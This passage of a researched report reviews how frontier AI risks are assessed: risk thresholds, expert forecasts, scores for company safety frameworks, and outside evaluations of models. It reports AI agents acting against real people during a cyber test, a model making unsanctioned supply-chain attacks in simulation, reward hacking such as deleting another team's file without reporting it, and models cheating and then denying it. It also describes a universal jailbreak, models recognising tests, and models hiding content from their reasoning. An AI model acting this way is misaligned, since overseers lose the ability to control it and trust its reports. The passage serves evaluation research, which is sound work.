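The last number turns the estimate into a threshold. Without AI, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year (0.01 × 100,000). If the authority accepts 500 more, a model may multiply the chance of success by 1.5 at most. A model that triples the chance would add 2,000 deaths, so its safeguards would have to keep three in four attackers from getting its help to bring the addition down to 500. The company could then test whether the model exceeds the 1.5 limit and whether the safeguards stop three in four attackers from getting help.

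Stelling and colleagues recommend such pairs of thresholds, but found that companies had not shown that their own pairs would keep the risk within a stated tolerance. No company in the study set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

The result in this example also depends heavily on the number of likely attackers, which a developer can't work out by testing its own model. If there were 100 capable attempts a year instead of ten, the same tolerance would allow a model to multiply the chance of success by only 1.05, an effect too small for any realistic experiment to detect. If instead the model doubled the original ten attempts as well as raising their chance of success, there would be 20 × 0.003, or 0.06, successes a year, and the model would add 5,000 expected deaths instead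 of 2,000.

Engineers have long broken possible accidents into steps in this way. The US nuclear regulator published the first large study of the kind, on reactor safety, in 1975. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, warn that the method assumes people can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. That assumption holds fairly well for a reactor but poorly for a general-purpose model, which people use for almost anything. Their paper, which followed a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that there is still no consensus on how best to model AI risks, although European rules already expect developers to use "state of the art" methods.

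### Who should decide how much risk to accept

In practice, developers usually decide how much risk is tolerable. The Seoul commitments left each company to say which risks were intolerable. This has practical advantages, because a developer knows its models and can revise its policy quickly. But the company earns the revenue, while most of the people who might die in an epidemic have no say in the decision. According to Stelling and colleagues, none of the 12 companies they assessed documented how it had set its tolerance, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance.

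Some companies also let themselves measure their own risk against that of competitors. In the May 2025 version of its framework, which Stelling and colleagues read, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without them, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI had a comparable clause. In the worked example, once one company has tripled the attackers' chance of success, a second company with an equally capable model can claim that it adds no risk. The first company can then make the same claim, even though the 2,000 expected deaths remain.

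The case for having subject experts set the risk tolerance instead is weak. They know more about the harm than almost anyone, but nobody chose them to make the trade-off for everyone else. Experts themselves seem to look to institutions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged that developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies had the most responsibility for addressing AI risks, but they were not asked which of these should set the tolerance.

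The governments that met in Seoul claimed a role in setting thresholds. Some American legislators want to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. A public authority has the best claim to decide because it answers, at least indirectly, to the people who bear the risk. That accountability is weaker if the authority keeps its standards secret. In August 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but would not publish it.

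Another approach is to treat some risks as intolerable and prohibit them outright, rather than accept a trade-off. Jackson and colleagues note that the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines do this. Prohibition works for a weapon that a state can agree not to build, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model because almost any capable model adds slightly to the chance of a catastrophe. Anyone setting a red line for AI still has to decide how large an increase is intolerable.

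### Asking experts for numbers

When nobody has enough data to calculate a risk, researchers can ask experts to estimate it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a typical procedure. Each expert first works alone, giving a best guess and a range. The experts then discuss their disagreements and revise their estimates, which the organisers combine. The aim is to link each level of performance on a test to a number, such as the chance that an attacker completes one step of an attack. The procedure reduces overconfidence, but it cannot supply knowledge that none of the experts has.

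The best-known study of this kind for biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025). They recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurately predicting world events. More than three quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular ability by early 2026.

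The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% in the scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's virology test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The experts' median was 1.25% in another scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

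Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model already did when the institute and SecureBio tested it in April 2025. The experts had linked this ability to a fivefold increase in risk, and a company or government that relied on their timetable would have prepared for it far too late.

The risk had not necessarily risen to 1.5%. If AI matched virologists by early 2026, it would probably have advanced quickly in other ways too, and the experts may have had that in mind. Some evidence also suggests that people do not update as their earlier answers imply. The institute surveyed another 77 forecasters after Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, contacted it in August 2025. By then o3 had already matched the virologists, but the median forecaster still put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. This was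 a different panel answering a slightly broader question, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The later survey tested the forecasters' judgement more directly. Active Site ran an experiment in which 153 novices spent eight weeks trying to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Half had only the internet, and the others also had AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked the forecasters beforehand what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

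| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the experiment found no significant difference between the groups. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so their larger error could also be partly chance.

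AI did well on a written test sooner than the experts had predicted, but they were too ready to believe that it would help people in a laboratory. Because these errors run in opposite directions, adjusting all expert estimates up or down would not correct them. The remedy is to test the estimates wherever possible, and the survey shows that forecasters respond to evidence. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk and nine raised it. The respondents also said they would roughly double their estimate, to 0.7%, if a future experiment found that AI made novices five times as successful.

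Even good experiments leave a wide range of plausible effects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* estimates from pooled data on Active Site's tasks that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If that were the effect on attacks in the worked example, the model would add 400 expected deaths a year, but the true figure could range from a small reduction to an increase of about 1,600. An experiment of this size couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold of 1.5.

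The medians also hide large disagreements. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Their answers moved closer together in the second round, after they had seen the experiment's results and each other's forecasts. They may have learned something, but people who see each other's answers also tend to converge whether or not they are right.

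The same difficulty appears in cybersecurity. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts made two rounds of estimates about one kind of attack. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage from an attack, than about the chance that a given step would succeed. The worked example needs intelligence agencies for these same quantities. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts. The models' estimates of risk were lower and less uncertain than the humans', so a company that used models as a cheap substitute for experts could end up with figures that made the risk seem lower and more certain.

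The survey of 272 experts was much broader, covering 24 areas of AI risk. If current trends continued, participants put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more in 18 of those areas. With practical precautions, they still put it above 10% for five areas, including weapons and cyberattacks, and above 5% for all 24. These figures are not directly comparable with the much lower 0.3% for an epidemic, because "catastrophe" here could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and one large financial disruption could cause such losses without killing anyone. A survey this broad can help people decide which risks to study first, but it cannot show how capable a model must be before a company should hold it back.

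### Scoring frameworks and companies

Stelling and colleagues also assessed what companies promise, scoring each of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One or two researchers did the first scoring, others reviewed it, and the team published the reasoning and quotations behind all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

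| Part of the framework | Median | Best company | Score if one company adopted every best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting tolerances | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

The last column is the most useful. A company that copied the best existing promise on every point would score 51%, almost three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything. Governance has the most room for improvement because good examples exist but few companies follow them. Companies have little to copy on risk analysis, which fits the lack of any agreed method. None of the 12 companies promised to let external evaluators write their reports without interference,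 so all scored zero on this point, which matters especially to outsiders.

The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard, which the reviewers describe as an aspiration. Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. The reviewers also chose the weights themselves, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Different choices can change the ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but the website AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

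A larger limit is that a framework shows what a company has promised, not what it does. A careful company with a brief policy may score below a careless one with a detailed policy, and the reviewers accept that outsiders can't tell the two apart without an audit. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 without a report. An earlier draft of the framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the next month it published a final version without them. Someone who read only the final version would not know that the thresholds had existed.

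The scores also did not measure whether a promise was any good. A company could earn credit for a clear threshold that was far too high, or for hiring an auditor with little expertise. Anthropic, for instance, scored 75% on external audit for promising roughly annual reviews, but the reviews would cover only whether it had followed its procedures. Anthropic has replaced its framework since the study, so its score is out of date.

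The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. For the July update, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI did best on risk assessment, mainly because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers.

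The index is more current than SaferAI's study and can show change over time. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models came close to danger thresholds. This makes it more important who sets the risk tolerance, because a company that sets its own can also relax it when a model gets close.

Its grades are harder to check than SaferAI's scores, though. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only the averages, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. Even a company that is careful with its models could lose marks on two of the indicators, which are whether it took part in the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence.

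### Reading the reports on model tests

Companies also publish reports on the tests they have run, and these are closer to practice than a framework is. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the sections on chemical and biological tests with STREAM, a checklist of the information readers need to interpret such tests. For most of the tests, two analysts worked separately, then the whole team settled disagreements and let each company comment.

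At least one report fully met each of eight criteria out of 23, and at least one partly met each of another eight. No report met any of the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of how the company had elicited the model's abilities, or a specific result that would have changed the company's conclusion.

Small omissions can change what a result means. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older model o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, so a reader could think that o3 was no better. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. On the version SecureBio recommends, where the model must pick all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the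 six tests and about the same on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

This supports the more serious complaint that the reports did not justify the companies' conclusions about safety. A company that reports expert-level scores and then says its model is below the danger threshold needs to explain why. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but did not say which result would show that they had reached that point. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently help people through the hardest stages of making a weapon, but did not say what result would have led it to a different conclusion.

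The companies' claim that their models gave novices little benefit was badly supported, but Active Site's experiment with models from mid-2025 found roughly the same thing. Readers of the companies' spring 2025 reports had no good way of knowing whether the claim was true, because the reports would have looked the same if it had been false.

Reports can also mislead when a company has tested its model poorly. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. A reader may spot such a problem if the report describes the method in enough detail, but finding out how much it affects the score requires running the test again.

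Reports may also be incomplete. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies reported tests of a model either before or after adding safeguards, but not both. Tests done before show what an attacker could gain by getting past the safeguards, and tests done after show how hard that would be. In the worked example, a regulator would need to compare both results with the tolerance.

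### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

Outside reviewers can ask better questions when they see a company's plans before it finishes testing. OpenAI gave reviewers this early access in 2025 for gpt-oss, the downloadable model that it retrained to estimate the worst-case risk. The three reviewers were METR (2025), SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, details of the training data and transcripts from tests of an older model, and had an hour to question the staff.

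OpenAI set the limits of the review. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and the quality of the tests, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. METR had made 17 of its own and says OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. This minor difference shows that even a simple count of adopted recommendations depends on who does it.

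Several of the changes improved the evidence. OpenAI trained the model on more examples of faulty laboratory procedures, so that the test came closer to a determined attacker's best effort. It replaced an outdated virology test and added a new one based on unpublished procedures, which the model couldn't have memorised. It also explained why it had not adopted three of the urgent recommendations. One reviewer, for example, had wanted to drop ProtocolQA, a test in which the model finds errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.

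ProtocolQA had become especially important because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert standard. The retrained gpt-oss also scored below the median expert's 42% on it. METR therefore asked OpenAI to say clearly what results would put a model in its "High" risk category. OpenAI replied that it made a "holistic" judgement from test results, possible threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had fixed internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk in advance, but it did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them.

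The reviewers could therefore improve the measurement without being able to check the threshold OpenAI compared it with. METR's review neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's conclusion that the model was below "High".

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would make downloadable models in general more dangerous. SecureBio found that the retrained version mostly did better than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which had not been retrained. But two newer Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the work, and OpenAI's own follow-up tests suggested that gpt-oss was not a significant advance on them. The comparison may well be accurate, but using other companies' releases as the baseline is a choice about which risks to accept, and the methodology review did not cover that choice.

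METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says the approval process did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI did ask it to remove a comparison between the draft and the published paper, which METR had used to describe how OpenAI responded on the thresholds. METR also advises developers on their safety frameworks, according to its *Progress Report* (2025).

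METR suggests that a company should ideally publish its thresholds and keep them fixed from one model to the next. If new tests make that impractical, the company could give updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before it runs the tests. Reviewers could then check, without access to the model, whether the company had changed the thresholds after learning the scores.

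## Tests that outside evaluators run on models

Outsiders usually have to test a model themselves to check its developer's results. Most of these tests take days or weeks, and anyone can run them once a model is public.

### How a time-limited test runs

The evaluator and the developer first agree on which risks the test will cover, which version of the model the evaluator will receive, and how long the evaluator will have access to it.

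Evaluators do much of their preparation before they receive the model. The AI Security Institute reports that in its early work it designed its experiments and drafted the report in advance, including the kinds of headline claim it expected to make. Directors and outside advisers could then check the plan before time ran short. This practice, called preregistration, also makes it harder for evaluators to choose whichever measure gives the most striking result. They leave the exact prompts open because they cannot know what will work on a model they haven't seen.

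The developer then provides access. For GPT-5, OpenAI supplied early checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved before release, and some of its own test results. The institute asks developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, so that its questions stay secret. OpenAI offers to retain no data when an evaluation requires it.

A common cybersecurity task is a "capture the flag" challenge. The evaluator hides a short piece of text in a computer system, and the model has to break in and find it. To do this, the model needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, returns the result of each action, tracks progress and lets it recover from errors.

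Evaluators then work on elicitation, trying different prompts, settings and tools. Sometimes they also train the model further or get past its safeguards to see what it can do without them. They tune the harness on one set of tasks and score the model on another, because tuning on the scored tasks would inflate the result.

Scoring is easy when the model either finds the hidden text or doesn't. For open questions, such as how to fix a failed experiment, experts write a marking guide and a second language model applies it. Evaluators check whether they can rely on the second model by comparing its marks with those of human experts. They may also give partial credit, because when every model fails a test, pass-or-fail scores don't show how close the next one is to passing.

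Finally, the evaluator compares the scores with those of people or older models and reports to the developer before the release. The institute planned its tests in tiers, so that a worrying result in one would trigger the next:

| Tier | Methods | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored elicitation, new attacks on safeguards, some probing by experts | One to two weeks |
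| Elevated | Full probing by experts, sometimes experiments with human users | Several weeks |

A model that raised concerns at every tier would need more than a month of testing. The institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too short even for the light tier and its checks. The plan also depends heavily on the light tier, since a dangerous ability that the automated tests miss will not trigger the longer tests. The institute listed this as an open scientific question.

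### AISI's pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they went well beyond their task. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs its tests.

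AISI also tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would behave in this way. Before the model's release, it gave GPT-6 Astra ordinary cyber evaluations and watched for attacks on systems outside the task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how it did this safely. It used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so GPT-6 Astra's commands received invented replies and could not reach a real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers, separate filters that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

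GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Some were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software or services that its targets rely on. An ordinary test of hacking ability could easily miss this tendency, because an agent that breaks the rules to reach its goal may just get a high score.

The comparison with earlier models is more informative than any single rate, because a simulation that encouraged attacks would probably have raised the rate for all three models. But a newer model may be better at detecting that the replies are invented, and may attack more often for that reason. The results also don't show how often the public product would carry out such attacks, because its classifiers are switched on.

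When AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many requests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the jailbreak worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over several steps. One such method is enough to disprove a claim that the safeguards can withstand expert attackers.

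### Testing models that anyone can download

Evaluators need no permission to test an open-weight model, one whose files the developer has published. They can take as long as they like, retrain the model, and know that they have the same version as everyone else.

AISI compared the cyber abilities of open-weight and closed models. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

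This result also limits what a closed model's safeguards can achieve. If a developer finds that its new model is dangerously good at hacking and protects it well, attackers may still be able to download a model of similar ability about half a year later. The safeguards give defenders time to prepare, but the developer can't learn how much time by assessing only its own model.

CAISI ran a broader comparison in September 2025, testing three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which has an interest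 in American companies doing well, but differences this large are hard to explain by a biased choice of tests. They matter most to businesses that build products on the model and less for stopping determined attackers, who could retrain any open-weight model, including an American one, to remove its refusals.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so the other could examine how the models themselves behaved.

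Anthropic placed the models in simulated high-stakes situations, often over many exchanges, to look for behaviour that rarely appears in ordinary use. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned in these tests than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4, meaning that it did fewer things its makers would not want. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and were more willing to help with simulated misuse.

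In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes. The Claude models might therefore suit a user who needs reliable facts better than one who can check the answers.

Anthropic said it compared findings with OpenAI because designing such scenarios involves too many choices for one research team to explore. Neither company had developed its models against the other's private tests, so the exchange could expose problems that each had missed in its own models. Anthropic's favourable result for o3 is also more believable because OpenAI is a competitor. But the models were already public, so the findings came too late to affect their release. Each company also chose which tests to run.

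### Gray Swan's comparison of how often agents cheat

Industry-wide comparisons are more useful to customers, who otherwise see each developer's results on its own tests. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an industry-wide comparison that covers 17 benchmarks. The company keeps the test items private so that developers don't train on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that defeats the purpose of its task. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

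| Model | Average share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, nearly the same as the two Claude models that scored 4.1%. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of a single scenario would score 0.8%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. Replacing one or two scenarios could therefore change the order of the top models. The wide confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, also makes small differences unreliable.

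One badly designed task cannot explain the gap between the best and worst models, because Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to average 62.8%. But a model's score on this benchmark doesn't establish how safe it is in other respects. Google's newest models were among the strongest in another Gray Swan test, which measures whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

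Gray Swan tested GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and found that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding. If each attempt were independent, someone who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, but safeguards that rarely fail on a single attempt may still offer little protection against someone who keeps trying.

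### Deciding what counts as cheating

The cheating scores also depend on the evaluator's judgement about what a task allows. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra was asked to show its ability at chess and had access to a chess program. The model used the program in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. After Hoang defined "your own ability" as only the model's own thinking, the model used the program in none of five games.

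Five games are too few to show that the behaviour has gone, because a model that used the program in 45% of games would still have about a 5% chance of not using it in any of the five. But the change from 20 out of 20 is too large to be luck, so the model may have understood the original wording as permission to use tools. Its failure to mention the program is harder to excuse.

Evaluators can't reliably learn whether a model cheated by asking it afterwards. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AISI found that all five frontier models it tested had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. People and AI judges who read records of the runs can also make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore builds shortcuts into coding tasks so that software can detect when a model takes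 one. This makes counts of cheating more reliable, but a model may still cheat in ways the evaluator didn't plan for.

### Comparing AI with people

Some risks, such as persuasion, depend on how people respond to a model, so evaluators need experiments with people as well as automated tests. AISI has run large experiments, published in *Science*, on what makes conversational AI persuasive.

Many scores are also hard to interpret without human scores to compare them with, and the comparison depends on which people are tested. A model that outperforms unmotivated volunteers may still do worse than a motivated expert. The AI Security Institute points out that evaluators have to decide what expertise the people need, how long they get, whether they may use the internet and whether they have a reason to do well.

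### Why finding nothing proves less than finding something

A model that fails a test has failed only with the prompts, tools and time the evaluator used, so a null result is weaker evidence than a positive one. In the earlier invented example, a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability, and the test detects that ability 70% of the time. Suppose the test also gives a false alarm for 2% of models that lack the ability. A positive result then raises the chance from 10% to about 80%, and a null result lowers it to about 3%. If the evaluator is rushed and the test detects the ability only 30% of the time, a positive result still raises the chance to about 63%, which deserves attention, but a null result lowers it only to about 7%, which gives little reassurance.

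The number of runs also matters when evaluators test for a harmful tendency. A model that misbehaves in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of behaving well in all 100 runs of a test. If customers used it a million times in similar situations, it would misbehave about 30,000 times.

Positive results can also be wrong, and an important reason is that models cheat. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models had obtained impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in its scoring software, although they showed that they knew users did not want this. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, warns that evaluators increasingly need to look for such loopholes as models get better at solving problems.

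Checking whether a model cheated can change a test result substantially. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people reviewed the successful runs and METR stopped counting those in which the model had cheated.

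### Elicitation and the harness

Underestimates are harder to correct, because nobody can review the successes that a model might have had with better tools. In AISI's tests on simulated networks, performance improved by up to 59% when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). Performance was still improving at the largest budget AISI tried, so even the best score did not show the limit of the models' ability.

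The harness can have a similar effect. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the important parts available. An evaluator using a simpler harness would have underestimated the model. OpenAI recommends describing a score as a lower bound if performance is still improving when the evaluator stops.

It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs $20 and 5% succeed, an attacker can expect to pay about $400 for one success. That is cheap for breaking into a valuable system, so a 5% success rate is less reassuring than it sounds.

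To compare models, METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for each one, and it retested models after changing its tasks and software. Readers can then be more confident that a difference in scores comes from the models. But a shared harness may suit one model better than another, and it may not show what either could do at its best. An evaluator with enough time can run both a standardized test and one designed to get the best performance from each model, and report the results separately.

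OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent, and advises them on elicitation. This reduces the risk that evaluators underestimate a model because they don't know how to use it. It also makes their tests more like OpenAI's, so both are more likely to miss the same things. Evaluators can limit that risk by also testing the model with their own harnesses.

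### A tested version that differs from the released one

Testing an earlier version of a model gives evaluators more time, but the developer may change the model before release. The AI Security Institute once considered doing most of its work on "proxy" models, which would be available earlier and similar to the final product, but it had no agreed way to decide how similar a proxy had to be. A small change in training might leave a model's knowledge of chemistry unchanged but make the model much more likely to share it.

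The product can also change after release. The institute mentions new tools, further training for particular fields and the ability to handle longer documents, any of which could make earlier results outdated. It suggests retesting after significant changes. Outsiders can retest public products, but they may not know a product has changed unless the developer tells them.

An evaluator may also choose to test a version that differs from the public product, as AISI did when it switched off GPT-6 Astra's classifiers. The report can prevent confusion by identifying the model, settings, tools and safeguards tested. Without those details, readers might disagree about whether the result measures the public product or what the model can do without safeguards.

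### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, among the weaknesses of testing shortly before release. Its test of GPT-5.5 shows how hard this awareness is to rule out. Apollo looked for sandbagging, or hiding ability, by leading the model to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly on each task, so it did not appear to be sandbagging. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment. Apollo found no such signs in the comparison samples.

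The model may have answered honestly because it was not inclined to deceive anyone, or because it had guessed that the test measured honesty. The scores alone do not show which explanation is right. The difference between 52% and zero suggests that the threat built into the test made the model suspicious, so a more natural scenario might give clearer evidence.

Apollo knew about the problem only because GPT-5.5 had written out its suspicions. Evaluators may soon be unable to rely on models doing this. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) drew on AISI's pre-release tests to report that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

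One experiment measured the hardest mathematics problems models could solve without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The limit for the earlier models AISI tested was about six minutes. Working out that it is being tested probably takes a model much less thought than a 40-minute problem, so a model may now be able to do this without leaving any sign in its written reasoning.

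AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. Still, the finding makes harmless-looking reasoning weaker evidence of good intentions. If GPT-6 Astra had taken Apollo's test and written nothing suspicious, the evaluators would have had less reason to be reassured than with an older model.

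Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic, but AISI's incident in August shows the danger of giving agents real systems to work on. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work, where there are fewer signs that it is being tested. But the developer holds most of those records, and an outside team with a few days' access to the model will not normally see them.

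## Assessments and investigations carried out inside companies

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR carried out a series of assessments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It saw some of the companies' internal records, unreleased models and private judgements about risk. The companies decided how much to show METR and had a large say in how much of that material the public could read.

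### Reviewing Anthropic's argument about sabotage

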